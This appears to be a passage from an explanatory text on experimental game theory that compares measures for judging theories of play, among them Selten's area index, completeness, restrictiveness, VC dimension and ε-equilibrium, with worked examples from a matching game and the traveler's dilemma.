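|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit QRE, any λ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Payoff monotonicity | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| QRE with unrestricted disturbances | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Nash equilibrium and unrestricted QRE both score zero, Nash because it allows only a single point and QRE because it allows every outcome. Nash equilibrium would also have scored zero if people had played 52% and 11%. A theory that predicts a point or a curve will almost never exactly match the observed frequencies of mixed play, so it needs a tolerance.

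Suppose a theory scores a hit if both observed frequencies are within a fixed number of percentage points of some pair it allows. The theory's area must then also include every pair within that tolerance. Recalculating the index for the same observation gives the following.

| Tolerance | Nash equilibrium | Logit QRE | Payoff monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 5 points | −0.01 | −0.13 | 0.73 |
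| 12 points | −0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 15 points | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

Each of the three theories ranks first at some tolerance. Logit QRE misses the data by about 10 points and Nash equilibrium by 14, so each jumps in the ranking once the tolerance is as large as its error. A researcher who set the tolerance after seeing the data could therefore choose which theory wins. She could use the margin of sampling error instead, but that margin shrinks as she collects more data, and Nash equilibrium would again be rejected for being slightly wrong.

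Another weakness of the area is that prediction rules with a few adjustable parameters typically trace out curves or surfaces with no volume. Einsiedler (2026) points out in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* that the index then treats all of them as maximally restrictive, however much behaviour they can approximate.

### How much of the predictable behaviour a theory captures

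A graded measure avoids the question of what counts as a hit. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, define the completeness of a theory as

(baseline's error − theory's error) / (baseline's error − smallest achievable error).

The baseline is a naive prediction, such as random choice. A theory scores 0% if it predicts no better than the baseline and 100% if no theory could predict better from the same information.

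In the 90-cent game, the prediction that everyone tosses a coin is wrong by 14 points for Row and 27 for Column, so its sum of squared errors is 925. Nash equilibrium is wrong by 14 and 13 points, for a sum of 365. Since the smallest achievable error for the two frequencies is zero, Nash equilibrium is (925 − 365)/925 = 61% complete, meaning that it removes 61% of the coin-toss prediction's error. Logit QRE with the best-fitting λ is 84% complete.

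The smallest achievable error in predicting individual choices is above zero. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues studied games with three actions per player that were new to the people playing them. They estimated the smallest error with a lookup table, which predicts for each game the action people chose most often in that game in the rest of the data. This works because they had many choices from every game.

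In 359 games with no strictly dominated action, the cognitive hierarchy model predicted the wrong action 49% of the time, compared with about 66% for random guessing. People disagreed so much about what to play that even the lookup table, which predicts the most common action in each game, was wrong 41% of the time. The model was therefore (66 − 49)/(66 − 41) = 68% complete, meaning it achieved 68% of the table's improvement over guessing.

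Completeness depends on which games the experimenter chooses. The same model was 97% complete in 175 games where one action was much better than the others against a random opponent. Nash equilibrium varies far more in the traveler's dilemma. With the large penalty, people named 201 on average, when random choice would give 240 and the equilibrium is 180, so Nash equilibrium is 71% complete for the average. With the small penalty the average was 280, and the figure is −525%. (It can be negative because random play is not among the theory's predictions.)

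### How badly a theory fits made-up data

Flexible theories have an advantage in completeness, because the researcher scores the version that fits best. In *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) therefore add a second measure, restrictiveness, which they call a "quantitative extension of the idea of falsifiability". The researcher generates many artificial data sets at random, fits the theory to each as closely as possible, and divides the theory's average error by the baseline's. The result ranges from 0 for a theory that can fit anything to 1 for a theory that fits the artificial data no better than the baseline.

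Unlike Selten's area, restrictiveness gives partial credit for near misses. In the version published in 2026, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang illustrate this with two outcomes, each between 0 and 1. One theory requires the second outcome to exceed the first. Another divides the square of possible outcomes into a chessboard and allows only the squares of one colour. Both have an area of one half, but every point on the chessboard is close to an allowed square, so the second theory has a restrictiveness of about 0.02, compared with about 0.30 for the first.

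The same calculation gives these scores for the 90-cent game, with artificial frequencies drawn evenly from the whole square and a coin toss as the baseline.

| Theory | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 61% | 1.96 |
| Logit QRE, best λ | 84% | 0.56 |
| Payoff monotonicity | 100% | 0.50 |
| QRE with unrestricted disturbances | 100% | 0 |

Logit QRE is only slightly more restrictive than monotonicity, even though it allows only the points on a curve while monotonicity allows a fifth of the square. The curve runs around most of the rectangle that monotonicity allows, so few points in the rectangle are far from the curve. Nash equilibrium scores above 1 because its prediction, (1/2, 1/10), is further from most random points than the centre of the square is.

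Fudenberg, Gao and Liang prefer one theory to another if it does at least as well on both completeness and restrictiveness, and better on one of them. By that rule, unrestricted QRE is worse than monotonicity, which is just as complete and rules out much more. The rule doesn't rank the other three, because the more complete ones are less restrictive.

They applied both measures to 466 games with three actions per player. In the artificial data, they allowed only frequencies of at most one third for strictly dominated actions and at least one third for strictly dominant ones.

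| Model | Adjustable parameters | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive hierarchy | 1 | 43.6% | 0.992 |
| Logit level-1 | 1 | 72.7% | 0.970 |
| Logit cognitive hierarchy | 2 | 72.9% | 0.971 |

The crude logit level-1 model, in which a player responds noisily to an opponent who chooses at random, does almost as well as the one that adds further levels of reasoning. All three models fit real behaviour much better than they fit artificial behaviour, so flexibility can't explain their success. By contrast, a three-parameter version of prospect theory, which combines probability weighting with curved utility, was 95% complete for people's valuations of simple gambles but had a restrictiveness of only 0.28. It would have fitted most conceivable valuations fairly well, as long as people preferred better gambles to worse ones.

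The comparison of games didn't include Nash equilibrium or QRE, and it used players' first attempts at unfamiliar games, before they could learn what others do. An equilibrium theory might do relatively better with experienced players.

### Parameters chosen before the data

Restrictiveness measures how flexible a theory is, but completeness is based on the theory's best-fitting version. Einsiedler proposes scoring a theory with parameter values from earlier research instead. When she applied this to gambles, prospect theory kept about two-thirds of its completeness. A theory of disappointment aversion, in which people especially dislike results below what they consider a gamble to be worth, kept only 3%.

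Taking the parameter from other experiments can change the ranking in the matching game too. With the λ of about 1.5 estimated from Ochs's experiments, logit QRE predicts 89% for Up and 24% for Left in the 90-cent game. Its completeness falls from 84% to 33%, while that of Nash equilibrium stays at 61% because it has no parameter to estimate. So logit QRE describes this game better than Nash equilibrium after the fact, but would have forecast it worse.

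### Experiments that a theory cannot fail

A theory can also look good because its supporters chose an easy test. Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, imagine Alice, who has a theory of individual choice, and Bob, a sceptical journal editor. Alice picks the questions but can't alter people's answers. Bob wants to know whether any answers could have contradicted her theory.

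Their measure is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of either-or questions Alice can put in a questionnaire so that her theory fits every possible pattern of answers. Any longer questionnaire has at least one pattern of answers that would refute her theory.

Suppose Alice claims that a person has some fixed probability of rain in mind and chooses whichever option has the higher expected payment. She asks two questions:

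- $10 if it rains, or $5 for certain? The person should take the bet if her probability of rain is above 50%.
- $10 if it rains, or $3 for certain? She should take the bet if it is above 30%.

She could take both bets, neither, or only the second. If she takes only the first, no probability fits, and the theory is wrong. The same problem would arise with any two questions about rain. Each answer reveals only which side of some cutoff her probability is on, and two cutoffs divide the possible probabilities into three ranges, but there are four patterns of answers. One question can never refute the theory and two always can, so its VC dimension is 1. (Basu and Echenique's general formula equates the dimension with the number of possible states of the world, which is one too many in this example.)

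The dimension grows roughly in line with the number of states, so Bob doesn't need many questions to trust a test of expected utility. With ten states, 11 questions are enough. But if people may consider a range of probabilities and judge each option by its worst case, the dimension is infinite with three or more states. Alice could then find a questionnaire of any length on which no answers would contradict the theory.

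Basu and Echenique built the measure for individual choices, and it doesn't transfer well to games. Applied literally, it would classify Nash equilibrium as unfalsifiable, because a supporter could fill an experiment of any size with games in which nobody's action affects their own payoff. Bob's question is still worth asking about any experiment presented as confirming equilibrium.

### What the errors cost

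All these measures count a gap of ten percentage points as equally serious wherever it occurs, but players presumably care more about what they lose. Suppose Row plays Up 60% of the time and Column plays Left 10% of the time in the matching game with rewards of 9 and 1. A few hundred plays would suffice to reject Nash equilibrium. But Up and Down are both worth 0.9 to Row, so Row loses nothing. Column loses 0.02, earning 0.58 instead of the 0.60 it could earn by always playing Right.

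An approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, allows for small losses like these. Its condition is Nash's with ε subtracted from the right-hand side:

Uᵢ(σ) ≥ Uᵢ(σ₋ᵢ, σ′ᵢ) − ε.

The frequencies above form an ε-equilibrium for any ε of at least 0.02.

A tolerance in payoffs, unlike one in percentage points, can allow more deviation in one direction than in the other. If Column plays Left 10% of the time and ε is 0.02, Row can play Up as often as 60% of the time but no less than 49%. The range is uneven because Column plays Right the other 90% of the time, and Right is Column's better action when Row favours Up but the worse one when Row favours Down.

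In the traveler's dilemma, if both people name 300, either could gain at most 4 by switching when the penalty is small and 179 when it is large. With ε = 4, both naming 300 is therefore an approximate equilibrium only when the penalty is small, even though it is as far from the Nash equilibrium as the rules allow.

*Measuring Players' Losses in Experimental Games* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1997) estimated such losses in several experiments. Players lost between $0.03 and $0.64 each on average, in games with stakes of $2 to $30. Fudenberg and Levine also allowed for what players could have known. In a game with several turns, someone who always ends the game at once never sees what the opponent would have done next. She may be making the best choice given her experience, even if she would earn more by continuing.

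Small losses are good evidence for approximate equilibrium only if careless players would have lost much more. In the 90-cent game, Row players earned about 4.7 cents a round less than the best available 20.7 cents. They would have fallen 6.5 cents short by tossing a coin, so they avoided only about a quarter of that loss. Column players lost 0.6 cents and would have lost 1.4 cents by tossing a coin.

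Approximate equilibrium therefore isn't a good defense of Nash equilibrium in this game. It allows the observed frequencies only if ε is at least 4.7 cents, more than half of what Row earns in equilibrium. An ε that large allows about 19% of the square of possible frequencies, almost as much as payoff monotonicity does.

### Nash equilibrium as a benchmark

Researchers disagree about what to do with an exact theory that they know to be false. Camerer (1997), in *Progress in Behavioral Game Theory*, asks whether game theory is "meant to describe actual choices by people and institutions or not". If it instead describes how perfectly rational players would behave against each other, a laboratory result can show that people differ from such players but not that the theory is wrong.

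Some researchers value Nash equilibrium as a benchmark because its failures are easy to interpret. The own-payoff effect, for example, is evidence of something the theory leaves out. Since the theory has no adjustable parameters, nobody can hide the failure by re-estimating one. Altruism, noise and risk aversion each imply a different pattern of departures from equilibrium, which researchers can look for.

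The opposing view is that researchers already know Nash equilibrium will fail in many experiments, so another rejection teaches them little, and that a new theory should have to beat the best existing description of behaviour. Camerer, Ho and Chong's proposal to make QRE the standard benchmark reflects this view.

Machine learning provides a more demanding standard. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024) analyses over 90,000 choices in more than 2,400 games that people were playing for the first time. According to its abstract in the NOMIS Foundation's *Publications in Economics by NOMIS researchers* (2025), a neural network trained on these choices predicted them better than the leading theories did, so the theories miss regularities that a model can capture. But a researcher would learn less from the network's errors than from those of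 Nash equilibrium, because she couldn't trace the network's errors to a particular assumption.

The two positions are compatible if the benchmarks are used for different purposes. Nash equilibrium is the better starting point for finding out which assumption fails, and the best noisy model is the better standard for judging a new theory of behaviour. For forecasting, the choice depends on whether the researcher knows the noisy model's parameters in advance.

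A fair comparison also requires giving each theory the same additions. *A Correction and Re-Examination of "Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 x 2 Games"* revisits a comparison that included impulse balance equilibrium, which has loss aversion built in. When the researchers added loss aversion to the other alternatives to Nash equilibrium, those alternatives outperformed impulse balance equilibrium.

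Nash equilibrium also predicts the 90-cent game better when it includes the risk aversion that Goeree and colleagues estimated from a different game. This corrects its prediction for Left and raises its completeness from 61% to 79%, close to the 84% that logit QRE reaches after fitting λ to the data. Adding noise as well raises completeness to about 99% but requires two fitted numbers.
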